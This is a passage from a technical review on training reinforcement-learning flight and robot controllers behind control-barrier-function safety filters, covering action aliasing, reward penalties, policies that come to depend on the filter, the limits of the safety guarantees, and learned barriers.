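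The alternative is to run the filter during training as well. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried this in simulation and on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. They found that the policy learned to account for the filter and performed better. But the filter's effect on what the policy learns depends on how the engineer connects the two.

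### Where the filter sits in the training loop

Most of the algorithms discussed here train two neural networks, the policy (also called the actor) and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the aircraft gives command u in state x, with later rewards counting for less. This estimate is written q(x, u). Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy receives an observation and proposes a command u.
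2. The filter passes u or replaces it with a safe command u_s.
3. The simulator applies the result for one time step and returns the next state and a reward.
4. The critic adjusts its estimate to fit that reward.
5. The policy's weights change in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

The designs differ in whether the filter runs in training at all, and in which command the learning algorithm credits with the reward:

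| Design | Filter runs in training | Command credited with the reward | What the policy can learn about the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only in flight | No | The proposed one, which is also the applied one | Nothing |
| Filter as part of the environment | Yes | The proposed one | Only its effect on motion and reward |
| The same, with a penalty | Yes | The proposed one | Each correction lowers the reward |
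| Filter as part of the policy | Yes | The applied one | How u_s changes when u changes |

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) also covers methods that build the barrier into the critic or the training loss. For methods that strictly enforce the barrier condition, it lists two open problems, deadlock and states where no command is permitted. Both also occur without learning, as described in earlier sections.

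Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both cases. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filtered policy can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint. A barrier that rules out useful airspace can still reduce performance, because the policy can only do as well as the filter's safe set allows. The proofs concern the best policy that exists, which training may not find.

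### How projection erases the learning signal

In the running example, the filter limits the closing speed to 100 m/s at a distance of 1,000 m. Suppose that the task would go best at 80 m/s, and that the reward is minus the square of the difference between the applied speed and 80. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the filter's correction:

| Proposed speed | Applied speed | Reward | Reward with penalty |
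|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m/s | 80 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 90 m/s | 90 m/s | −100 | −100 |
| 100 m/s | 100 m/s | −400 | −400 |
| 150 m/s | 100 m/s | −400 | −650 |
| 200 m/s | 100 m/s | −400 | −1,400 |

Without the penalty, every proposal above 100 m/s leads to the same motion and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. An accurate critic has zero slope above 100 m/s, so the policy's weights do not change there. Nothing in training pushes a policy that starts at 150 m/s to slow down, although the best speed is well within the limit.

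If the policy chooses a velocity in two dimensions, the filter removes only the excess speed towards the fence. For example, if the policy proposes 150 or 200 m/s towards the fence and 60 m/s along it, the filter outputs 100 m/s towards the fence and 60 m/s along it in either case. The policy can still learn how fast to fly along the fence but not how fast to approach it. In a corner where two barrier conditions apply at once, the filter may fix both components, and the policy then learns nothing about either.

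Making the filter part of the policy does not solve this. The update then multiplies three derivatives,

(∂u/∂W) · (∂u_s/∂u) · (∂q/∂u_s),

where W stands for the policy's weights. The critic now trains on applied commands only, and its slope at 100 m/s correctly favours slowing down. But the middle factor is zero, because a small change to a proposal of 150 m/s leaves the applied speed at 100. The whole product is therefore zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the flat region exists only in the critic's estimate, which is never perfect, and its errors can keep the policy moving. The zero in the filter's own derivative is exact, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in this design.

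Random exploration can restore the learning signal when the policy's average proposal is close to the limit. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 105 m/s and a standard deviation of 10 m/s, about 31 percent of them fall below 100 m/s and let the policy learn that slower is better. With a mean of 150 m/s, only about one in 3.5 million falls below 100 m/s.

Crediting the applied command, which produced the reward, can bias the training of such a policy. The usual update moves the mean towards commands that did better than expected and away from those that did worse. If the mean is 150 m/s, the applied speed is 100 m/s and the result is worse than expected, the update would push the mean up, further beyond the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that simple corrections avoid such bias.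 In the form that Markgraf and colleagues use, the critic rates the applied command, but the update changes the probability of the proposed one.

The penalty in the table is the usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment. It gives the reward a slope above 100 m/s, so training lowers the policy's output to the limit, and the task reward then lowers it further to 80 m/s. A heavily weighted penalty can keep the policy away from the limit even where the task requires flying close to it, because the critic's value estimates include future penalties.

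A penalty in the reward does not help when the filter is part of the policy, because the middle factor stays zero. Earlier researchers added the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This brings the proposed speed down to 100 m/s but not to 80, because the added term is zero at the limit. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future corrections from the proposed command. This critic's slope reaches the policy without passing through the filter.

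They tested these methods on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. Their filters used invariant sets and safe command sets instead of control barrier functions, but they corrected commands by the same kind of projection. The table shows two of the tasks, for an algorithm whose policy is deterministic. For each method that has a weight, it uses the one with the best return (total reward), and returns closer to zero are better:

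| Training method | Return, hovering quadrotor | Interventions | Return, obstacle course | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | −49.4 | 194 | −34.2 | 84 |
| The same, with a penalty | −42.8 | 46 | −32.7 | 80 |
| Filter in the policy | −66.3 | 200 | −51.3 | 82 |
| The same, with the correction in the loss | −49.3 | 193 | −26.1 | 44 |
| The same, with a second critic | −44.3 | 135 | −31.0 | 43 |

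As expected, the unmodified filter in the policy did worst. The quadrotor results are more striking. Hovering is safe and the best command often needs no correction, yet without a penalty the filter appears to have intervened at almost every step, so it was in effect controlling the quadrotor. Adding the penalty cut these interventions by about three quarters and improved the return.

On the obstacle course, where the best path runs close to the obstacles, the penalty barely helped. With the largest weight, interventions rose from 84 to 97 and the return fell to −48.1. Returns on this course had standard deviations of around 20, so small differences between the methods mean little. The designs with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to train. Putting the filter in the environment with a modest penalty is therefore the sensible choice for a first attempt.

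### A fixed-wing aircraft with a crude override

Squires and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated fixed-wing aircraft weighing about 7 kg, using their 2025 barrier on speed, pitch and height. The commands are the thrust T, the load factor N and the bank angle φ. The pitch θ and the heading change as in the F-16 filter's model, but this model also describes the speed V. In each time step Δt, a tenth of a second, the speed and pitch change by

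ΔV = Δt [(T − D)/m − g sin θ]

Δθ = Δt (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ)

where m is the mass and D is the drag, which grows with the square of the load factor. The bank angle appears only inside a sine or cosine, and this makes the set of permitted commands non-convex.

For example, suppose the aircraft is flying at 17.5 m/s with its nose 3 degrees up and a pitch limit of 10 degrees. The barrier may lose at most half its value in one step, so the pitch may rise by at most 3.5 degrees. Pulling 2.3 g while banked 30 degrees left or right raises it by 3.2 degrees, so both commands are permitted. Their average is the same pull with the wings level, which raises the pitch by 4.2 degrees and breaks the condition. The nearest permitted command can then be too hard to find in flight, as in the earlier discrete-time example.

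Squires and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a replacement. All of them rely on the wings-level evasive manoeuvre from which the barrier was built:

- The learned override uses a second neural network, trained to produce a safe command close to the policy's. Because the network can be wrong, the computer checks its output and searches for a safe command if the check fails.
- The line override searches only the commands between the policy's and the evasive manoeuvre, and takes the nearest safe one.
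- The single override applies the evasive manoeuvre itself, whatever the policy proposed.

The aircraft started at a height of 500 m and had to pass five waypoints while keeping its speed between 15 and 20 m/s and its height above 400 m. Each waypoint was 100 m beyond the last, up to 25 m to the side and up to 25 m higher or lower. The policy received a reward of 0.01 for every metre it got closer to the next waypoint, and up to 1 more for passing it, falling to 0.37 for a miss of 25 m. Squires and colleagues deliberately set up the task so that a policy could get more reward by breaking the pitch limit. With its nose 10 degrees up, the aircraft climbs only about 17 m in 100 m, and about one waypoint in six was more than 17 m above the one before.

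They also trained five ordinary learning methods for comparison. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) ignores safety. The other four try to limit a cost of 1 for every unsafe state. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) bounds the expected cost at each update. A Lagrangian version of TRPO raises the weight on cost while the cost is too high, and the feasible actor-critic (FAC) lets that weight vary with the state. The unrolling safety layer (USL) adjusts each command until a network predicts a low enough cost. Squires and colleagues give the rewards as learning curves over five runs:

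| Method | Reward | Unsafe episodes in training |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Highest | At least 10,000 |
| USL | Close to TRPO, then lower once its safety layer switched on | At least 10,000 |
| FAC | Much lower | At least 10,000 |
| CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO | Did not solve the task | At least 10,000 each |
| The three barrier overrides | Comparable to TRPO | None |

The proof predicts the absence of violations because the simulator used the same equations as the barrier, with no wind or sensor error. The more informative result is that the policies still earned high rewards and the choice of override made almost no difference. The single override changed commands the most when it acted, but it was needed least often, and the resulting commands varied least. Squires and colleagues suggest that the policy learned how much an override would disrupt its flight and avoided triggering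 one.

A likely explanation for this is that the single override makes the reward drop sharply at the limit, even though it causes action aliasing by turning every unsafe proposal into the same command. When a proposal crosses the limit, the aircraft suddenly levels its wings and stops turning towards the waypoint. With projection, a proposal just beyond the limit has almost the same result as one just inside it. A policy that explores both sides of the limit can learn from the drop in reward, so the override works much like a penalty.

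The result held only partly in a second task, in which a simulated car had to change lanes and keep its distance. The learned override earned more reward than the single one, although the single override still matched the best ordinary method. Each round of training took less time with the single override than with the learned one, at 20 seconds against 35 for the aircraft and 26 against 77 for the car.

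The car task also showed that a penalty can encourage crashes. Some methods meant to limit cost learned to crash early, because a crash ended the episode at a cost of 1, while driving on could have led to a higher cost.

### Hiding the filter from the learner

Raguse and colleagues, most of whom work at the German Aerospace Center, keep the filter's interventions out of the learning signal. A conventional controller produces most of the control command, and the policy adds a correction for errors in the aerodynamic model. The policy learns this correction by comparing the aircraft with a reference model of how the tracking error would shrink if the aerodynamic model were exact.

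The filter interferes with this comparison. When it stops a roll at the limit, the aircraft departs from the reference, and the policy treats the departure as a modelling error and strengthens its correction. The filter removes the extra command, so the departure remains and the policy strengthens its correction again.

The solution is called pseudo-control hedging, and engineers originally developed it for actuators that reach their limits. The computer takes the part of the command that the filter removed and removes it from the reference model too. Let e be the aircraft's tracking error, e_ref the error in the reference model, a the policy's correction, Δ the modelling error, s the part removed by the filter, and K a positive constant. Then

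de/dt = −Ke + a + Δ − s

de_ref/dt = −K e_ref − s.

The policy's reward depends on the difference ε = e_ref − e, which changes as

dε/dt = −Kε − a − Δ.

The filter's contribution s has cancelled out, so the policy can hold ε at zero only by choosing a = −Δ, which exactly corrects the modelling error. Without hedging, the reference model would omit s, and training would push the policy towards a = s − Δ, which also cancels the filter's contribution.

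Raguse and colleagues trained the policy for 130 million steps with randomly varied model errors. Its input included the current observation and the previous three, which helps it infer these errors. They then simulated one flight with two turns, a 250 m climb and an increase in speed, limiting roll and pitch to 30 degrees.

The conventional controller alone tracked the pitch commands poorly and exceeded the roll limit. With the policy, the filter and hedging, the aircraft followed its commands accurately except at about 35 and 65 seconds, when the commands were unsafe and the filter kept the aircraft within its limits. Without hedging, the policy's estimates of the modelling errors grew until they reached their preset bounds, which could make the aircraft less stable.

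A single flight reported without performance figures shows that the mechanism works, but not how much it improves control. Hiding the filter from the policy suits only a policy with a narrow task like this one. A policy that chooses the route needs to learn where the filter will stop it, or it will keep steering toward the boundary.

### Do policies come to depend on the filter?

A policy that trains behind a working filter never collides, so any collision penalty in its reward never takes effect, and the policy may not learn to avoid collisions itself. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to study this and related questions. They varied the learning algorithm, the type of filter and how the filter was connected to the learner, repeated each combination with ten random seeds, and tested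 the policies with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it.

Hamilton and colleagues' policies learned best with filters that switch to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set, not with those that make the smallest change to the command. This fits the success of the single override on the fixed-wing aircraft. They also reran earlier studies that had claimed large benefits for safe learning methods. Almost all of the benefits disappeared once they corrected for unequal starting conditions and tuning.

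Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how large the dependence can be. Their policies moved a simulated robot across a plane to a goal, past randomly placed obstacles. Some policies trained with a barrier filter, some with an extra reward based on the barrier, and some with both. Each policy then faced 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
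|---|---|---|
| No filter, no barrier reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained without a filter. So besides failing to learn about obstacles, it had learned to move in ways that worked only with the filter.

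The barrier reward prevented most of this. Up to a constant weight, it adds

min(dh/dt + γh, 0) + e^(−‖u − u_s‖²/σ²) − 1

to the ordinary reward, where dh/dt is the rate that the proposed command would cause and σ is a scale that the designer chooses. Both parts are zero if the proposal is safe. For a proposal of 150 m/s at 1,000 m in the running example, the first part is −50. The second part favours proposals close to the safe command, but it levels off at −1 when the correction is large. The first part still has a slope there, so even a very unsafe proposal produces a learning signal.

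With the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier reward did 0.8 percentage points better than the one trained with the reward alone, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The reward therefore accounts for almost all of the policy's ability to work without the filter. The filter made learning faster and prevented violations during training. It may also have helped the policy handle disturbances. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7 percent of tests with the filter off, compared with 87.6 percent for the one trained with the reward alone.

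Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way can do without the filter in operation, and they had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without one. An aircraft still seems to need the filter, since the best policy failed 73 times in 1,000 tests with it off and 10 times with it on.

Some dependence on the filter may be useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. With a safety filter and a penalty for triggering it, the average interval was 0.385 seconds for a pendulum and 0.281 seconds for a quadrotor. Without either, the averages fell to 0.266 and 0.222 seconds. One explanation in the paper is that the policy can use the filter as a safety net. But the test removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

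The evidence suggests that a policy is at real risk of depending on the filter when the filter makes the smallest possible correction and the reward doesn't discourage that dependence. A penalty usually reduces it, as the hovering quadrotor also showed, but the obstacle course showed that the penalty's weight has to suit the task. Evidence from aircraft is thin. The percentages measured with the filter off come from a robot that can set its velocity directly. Squires and colleagues report no flights with the override off, so their low number of overrides is only indirect evidence that their policies had learned to fly safely. The network on the X-62A model only had to hold level flight.

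A policy's dependence on the filter does not weaken the safety guarantee while the guarantee's assumptions hold. It matters when the filter fails, when a pilot switches it off, or when the policy relies on it for long periods. In the last case, the aircraft spends more time at the edge of the safe set, where a small error in the model or the position estimate can carry it outside. An engineer can test for dependence in simulation before the first flight by counting interventions with the filter on and crashes with it off.

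## What can still go wrong when a learned policy flies behind the filter?

The proof in the first section assumes nothing about the nominal controller, so if the proof's premises hold, the aircraft stays in the safe set whatever the policy commands, even if the training went wrong. Singletary and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers with such a filter can test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks".

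*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* makes the strongest version of this claim. It defines a perfect filter as one that passes every command that keeps the system inside the largest control invariant set and replaces all others. Behind a perfect filter, any learning algorithm is safe throughout its training, including the start, when its commands are close to random. Tests with a simulated car agree with this theorem. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre after each proposed command and checked that the car could stop safely. With this filter, the car never broke a constraint in five training runs on each of two tasks. With a second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, the car did break constraints, though less often than under two training methods without a filter.

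A filter can also prevent collisions when the policy is poor. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four simulated traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it.

So the claim is correct as long as the premises hold. But the policy decides where the aircraft flies, and the premises have to hold there. Engineers can check the model, the barrier and the sensors only under a limited range of conditions, and reinforcement learning may take the aircraft outside that range if the reward is higher there. A policy can strain the guarantee in several ways:

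| Problem | Premise under strain | What is at risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy presses on the boundary | Accurate model | Safety | Simulation |
| Its commands are abrupt or random | Smooth commands | Mostly performance | Reasoning, one simulation |
| No permitted command meets the barrier conditions | Valid barrier | Safety | Simulation |
| No barrier covers the hazard | None, as the guarantee does not apply | Safety | Simulation, F-16 flights |
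| The observations are unlike those in training | None directly | Performance, and safety if another premise is weak | Simulation, a walking robot |
| The aircraft never completes its task | None | Performance | Theory, simulation |

### Pressing on the boundary

Suppose the velocity filter in the running example has a robustness term of 3 m/s, so that it allows a closing speed of 147 m/s at 1,500 m from the fence. If the policy commands 100 m/s, the barrier condition still holds with an unexpected tailwind of 50 m/s. If it commands 200 m/s, the filter cuts the command to 147 m/s, and any error above 3 m/s breaks the condition. One such error does not take the aircraft across the fence, but a policy that always commands 200 m/s is exposed to such errors at every step.

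Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule that the condition holds after a step exactly when the model error is no larger than the filter's margin plus any slack the command leaves. They tested this in simulation with filters that used Koopman models built from data. These models approximate nonlinear motion with linear equations in a larger number of variables.

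Their quadrotors were close to the limit of the safety condition in at most 3 percent of steps. A pair of legged robots with a speed limit, which earned more reward by running faster, were close to it in 69 and 99 percent. In those steps, the margin covered the model error 92 to 97 percent of the time for all the machines. But the condition failed in at most 0.1 percent of the quadrotors' steps, compared with 1.9 and 4.8 percent of the legged robots'. One of the legged robots broke its speed limit at least once in 80 percent of its runs. Larger margins almost eliminated the violations, but that robot's reward fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because it moved slowly.

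Learning can also make the model less accurate where it matters. Kushwaha and Biron first set the margin to cover 95 percent of the errors in data collected by an existing policy. With newly trained policies, that margin covered as little as 3 percent of the errors on the quadrotors. The first policy had almost always given the same command in the same state, so the fitting procedure could not separate the effect of the command from that of the state. For one of the four motors, the model had the wrong sign for the motor's effect on vertical speed. Adding larger random variations to the commands during data collection raised typical coverage to between 88 and 96 percent. Recalculating the margin without fixing the model made it 5 to 13 times larger and used up much of the control authority needed to hold altitude. By the same reasoning, data from smooth, ordinary flying would not show how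 accurate an aircraft's model is under a policy that flies very differently.

A reward for operating near the limit is not dangerous in itself. In one task, the simulated car earned more for driving fast around a circle close to a wall. With the filter that simulated a stop, the car never crossed the wall and ended with a higher reward than with the unfiltered policies.

The greater worry is that a policy will learn to exploit gaps in the filter. The F-16 pilots deliberately attacked the limits, but a policy can try millions of variations during training. If some manoeuvre made the filter underestimate the aircraft's drift, and the policy could earn reward beyond the fence, training would favour that manoeuvre. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Training can exploit only gaps that exist in the simulator, so a flaw that appears only on the real aircraft would go unnoticed until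 the aircraft flew.

Penalising corrections during training helps here too. With the penalty, Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor policies averaged at most 2.1 percent unsafe runs on any task, even with the filter off.

### Abrupt and random commands

The central theorem requires the applied command to vary continuously with the state. For the blending filter, Singletary and colleagues also require the nominal controller's command to vary continuously with the state, although they allow it to jump over time.

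Most neural networks meet this requirement, even if a small change in the observation sometimes produces a large change in the command. A policy that picks from a list of manoeuvres does not, because its command jumps when it switches from one manoeuvre to another. A policy that draws each command at random does not meet it either.

In practice this matters less than it seems. The computer holds each of the policy's commands until the next update, so between updates the command does not depend on the state. The command can then jump only in time, at an update, which the theorem for the blending filter allows. The filter also runs only at intervals, but the margin needed to cover the gaps can be based on the aircraft's limits, whatever the policy does. By this reasoning, erratic commands should mainly make the flight rough and inefficient.

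In a less reassuring experiment, Kushwaha and Biron trained two versions of a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart, both with the same type of filter. One version drew its commands from a distribution confined to the permitted range, and none of its test runs were unsafe. The other used a normal distribution whose average could lie outside that range, so the computer often had to cap its commands at the limits. This version was unsafe in 47 percent of test runs, including every run of one of its five trained policies. In a second task with the same cart, neither version was unsafe. Constant full-strength commands probably drove the cart into states that the filter could not correct, but the experiment does not establish this. The simplest precaution is to design the policy so that it can propose only permitted commands.

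### Running out of permitted commands

Barrier conditions can conflict with each other or with the aircraft's control limits (see earlier sections), and the policy affects how often they do.

In another of Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a simulated robot had to run along a corridor without touching the walls. It could push only in the direction it was facing, so it had to turn before it could avoid a wall, much as an aircraft has to roll before it turns. The filter looked only one step ahead and relaxed its conditions when no permitted command satisfied them. With policies from one learning algorithm, the filter relaxed its conditions in 10.6 percent of steps, and 26 percent of runs were unsafe. With policies from a second algorithm, the figures were 1.5 percent and 10 percent. Policies trained to limit violations were unsafe in 16 percent of runs without any filter, which made them safer than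 the first algorithm's filtered policies. Larger margins did not help, because they made the filter relax its conditions more often.

A backup barrier avoids this problem, but only while its model of the aircraft is correct. Kushwaha and Biron also tested their policies on quadrotors with altered dynamics. The three-dimensional quadrotor could only produce thrust within 10 percent of the amount needed to hover, so adding 5 percent to its weight used up half of its spare thrust. The heavier quadrotor fell below its minimum height in every run, even when the filter used an exact model of the original quadrotor. Policies trained with a penalty for violations instead of a filter did so in 65 and 73 percent of runs on the two tasks, possibly because they kept further from the limit.

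The filter worked much better under smaller disturbances. The filtered quadrotors never broke a protected limit when their commands arrived one step late or contained a constant error, or when a force equal to 3 percent of their weight pushed them downward. Under that force, ordinary policies without a filter broke a protected limit in up to 69 percent of runs.

These results suggest testing the policy and the filter as one system. Kushwaha and Biron accept a combination if at most 8 of 300 new runs are unsafe, which shows with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no more than 5 percent per run. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with a filter added. When each run included a random disturbance, their procedure selected larger margins for most of the three-dimensional quadrotors. Those margins cut the share of unsafe runs for the heavier quadrotors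 from 100 percent to between 0 and 16 percent.

The test requires no assumptions about the model, but it covers only one fixed policy under the conditions tested. The engineer has to repeat it after any further training. A risk of 5 percent per run is also far too high for civil aviation.

### Hazards that no barrier covers

The filter enforces only the limits its designers wrote into it. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's tasks, the barriers for the three-dimensional quadrotor covered only its minimum height. The quadrotor never broke that limit, but it exceeded limits on speed, angle or rotation rate in 12.6 percent of steps, about as often as with an unfiltered policy (12.2 percent). When they also penalized all violations during training, the violation rate fell to zero and the reward fell from 213 to 204. Such a penalty limits violations on average but does not guarantee that each step is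 safe.

For an aircraft, the obvious missing hazard is a stall. A learned policy that controls the throttle could worsen the speed losses seen in the F-16 tests. In a hypothetical example, the policy slows the aircraft from 200 to 110 m/s to save fuel. At the new speed, the filter predicts that a turn at 45 degrees of bank will have a radius of about 1,230 m instead of 4,080 m, so it lets the aircraft come much closer to the fence. But if the wing can supply at most 4 g at 200 m/s, it can supply only 1.21 g at 110 m/s, and the tightest level turn has a radius of about 1,810 m. The aircraft would either cross the fence or lose height.

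The best remedy is to add the missing barriers, as Arenas-Uribe and colleagues did for airspeed, roll, flight-path angle and altitude, although each added barrier makes it more likely that barriers will conflict. A filter with fewer barriers leaves some hazards to other parts of the system. Raguse and colleagues limit roll and pitch and assume that a separate controller keeps the airspeed, height and angle of attack stable. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the network would learn constraints that were desirable but not required.

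### Unfamiliar observations

When the filter turns an aircraft away from a fence, it may put the aircraft in a steep bank that never occurred in the policy's training. The policy's next commands could be poor. The theorem still applies, so poor commands alone affect only performance. They can become a safety problem if the policy controls something the filter does not, such as the throttle.

Training with the filter on exposes the policy to such situations, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and operation. But the surroundings can change after training. Cinun and Hu tested this on a four-legged robot in *SAFTER* (2026). The policy chose the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, using a laser scanner with a range of 5 m. A separate controller moved the legs.

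SAFTER uses a backup barrier. For each of the scanner's 120 rays, the computer checks whether the robot could stop without hitting the obstacle at the end of that ray. It checks this at 20 moments over the next four seconds, which gives 2,400 conditions, and merges these with the remaining conditions into one barrier. During training, SAFTER treats the filter as part of the policy, so each update includes the filter's effect on the command.

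The robot trained in simulation on five maps with round obstacles. Cinun and Hu then tested it on three new maps, with 500 runs on each. The low-shift map had more obstacles in similar rows, the medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had different obstacle shapes and even tighter gaps. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal with each method's filter on:

| Method | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
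|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no filter | Not reported | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Barrier without a backup manoeuvre | 90.1% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER, ignoring the filter's effect when updating the policy | Not reported | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| SAFTER, no penalty for corrections | Not reported | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |

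SAFTER helped the robot adapt to new maps. It also succeeded in 95.1 percent of runs on the training maps with its filter off. On two real courses, with 30 trials on each, the robot reached the goal in 73.3 and 76.7 percent of trials, compared with 63.3 and 16.7 percent for the best competing methods.

But safety also declined. None of SAFTER's failed simulated runs on the new maps timed out. On the high-shift map, the robot hit an obstacle, touched the outer wall or fell in 38.6 percent of runs with the filter on. The figure was 93.8 percent when training ignored the filter's effect on the commands. Both versions used the same filter, so the difference came from the policies.

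The failures are consistent with the theorem, which covers a simplified robot whose filter runs continuously. The real filter updated ten times a second and checked the stopping path only every 0.2 seconds. The guarantee also excludes obstacles the scanner cannot detect and errors in how the legs follow commands. Cinun and Hu do not say which of these caused the failures. Tight gaps may also have contributed. The filter requires almost 1 m of clearance on either side of the robot's centre once it has stopped, so the robot is outside the safe set in any gap narrower than about 2 m.

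Removing the penalty for corrections cut failures from 38.6 to 20.6 percent on the high-shift map, although the penalty helped slightly on the low-shift map. A policy that learns to avoid corrections on familiar maps may therefore be less prepared for unfamiliar ones. It would be sensible to test an aircraft's policy in unfamiliar airspace before relying on such a penalty. The robot could stop almost at once and faced only stationary obstacles, so its success rates are a poor guide to what an aircraft would achieve.

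An attacker can also create misleading observations, for example by making small changes to a camera image that cause a neural network to misread it. The filter should still catch the policy's unsafe commands if only the policy uses that camera, but if the filter also gets the aircraft's position from it, the assumption that the state is known no longer holds. *GUARDIAN* (2026) proposes a reachability-based filter that accounts for the uncertainty such attacks cause.

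### Safe flight without arrival

A policy may obey every barrier and still not complete its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that a filter can make a stable system circle forever, drift away without limit or settle at a false resting point, all while staying in the safe set. They adjust the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs to measure how well the system reaches its target. In their obstacle-avoidance simulations, adjusting both could remove the false resting points while preserving safety. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not apply directly to a neural network or a banking aircraft.

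Learned policies had the same problem in Cinun and Hu's tests. With the method of Yang and colleagues, the robot ran out of time in 14 to 17 percent of runs on the new maps. Its policy had been trained with a filter, so such training does not always prevent the problem.

A ground robot that runs out of time only fails at its task, but an aircraft also needs enough fuel to land. A designer could add a barrier equal to the remaining fuel minus the amount needed to fly home, with the flight home as the backup manoeuvre. The filter would then turn the aircraft back while it could still reach the runway, even if the policy had not finished its task.

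## Can the barrier itself be learned?

Engineers derived every barrier described so far by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft model becomes more realistic. Sum-of-squares programming can search for a barrier automatically, but it generally requires polynomial dynamics (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*). The equations of a banking aircraft contain sines and cosines, so they are not polynomial. A neural network can serve as a barrier without polynomial dynamics, and a large enough one can represent a barrier of almost any shape.

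A hand-made barrier can also waste airspace. *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) gives examples with barriers built from fixed evasive manoeuvres. If the manoeuvre is straight flight, two aircraft that point at each other at the same height are outside the safe set however far apart they are. A hostile pilot could use this to push a distant aircraft off course.

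If the evasive manoeuvre is a turn, the barrier can disrupt a safe encounter. Suppose two aircraft are about to pass left side to left side, each flying at 15 m/s with a turning radius of 72 m. If their courses are less than four radii (about 290 m) apart, they will reach a point from which the turn would bring them too close. The filter avoids that point by making them cross over and pass on the other side, barely further apart than the minimum distance. Without the filter, they could have passed at many times that distance.

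### A barrier learned from simulated encounters

Squires and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network. They placed two simulated aircraft at random positions and headings, flew an evasive manoeuvre for a fixed time, and recorded the smallest separation minus the required distance. That number is one sample of h at the starting state. After training on many samples, the network estimates h for new states without running a simulation. Any controller can produce the evasive manoeuvre.

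Squires and colleagues then used the filter itself as the evasive manoeuvre and repeated the process. The filter can turn the aircraft left in one encounter and right in another, so more starting states are safe. They proved that the safe set never shrinks from one round to the next if the network makes no errors. The set of permitted commands at a given state can still shrink, so they trained each new network on the larger of the old and new values of h. They also trained a network to predict how h would change after each command, so the finished filter needs no equations of motion, which is why they call the barrier "model-free".

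In the test, each aircraft flew at constant speed and height and could only go straight or turn left or right at 12 degrees per second. Coming within 25 m of another aircraft counted as a collision. Over five rounds, between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of encounters that the barrier had rated safe at the start ended in a collision, compared with 8.8 to 9.0 percent with the nominal controller alone. The paper does not make clear whether the flights with the nominal controller alone also started only from states that the barrier rated safe. If they did not, part of the improvement came from leaving out the most dangerous starts.

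Wherever the network overestimates h, the filter may allow a command that leads to a collision. Subtracting three standard deviations of the network's uncertainty from its output makes such errors rarer, but Squires and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee is lost. The only assurance left was the measured collision rate of up to one in 200 encounters, which is far too high for aviation.

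Much of the work since then has tried to recover a proof. In the 2025 work on fixed-wing aircraft described earlier, Squires, Odom and Kira returned to a hand-derived barrier. Other researchers still learn the barrier, but they train it to satisfy the barrier condition and then try to verify the result.

### The training loss and its gaps

The usual method draws sample states, labels them safe or unsafe, and adjusts the network to reduce a loss. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, use a loss of this form:

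L = Σ_safe max(0, m − h) + Σ_unsafe max(0, m + h) + w Σ_all max(0, m − dh/dt − γh).

Here m is a small positive margin and w is a weight. The sum over safe states is zero if h is at least m at each state, and the sum over unsafe states is zero if h is at most −m at each. The sum over all states is zero if every sample meets the barrier condition by at least m. Zhang and colleagues calculate dh/dt for the commands of a policy they train at the same time. Vertovec and colleagues instead use the best command within the control limits. They also start by training on the labels alone, then gradually introduce the derivative term.

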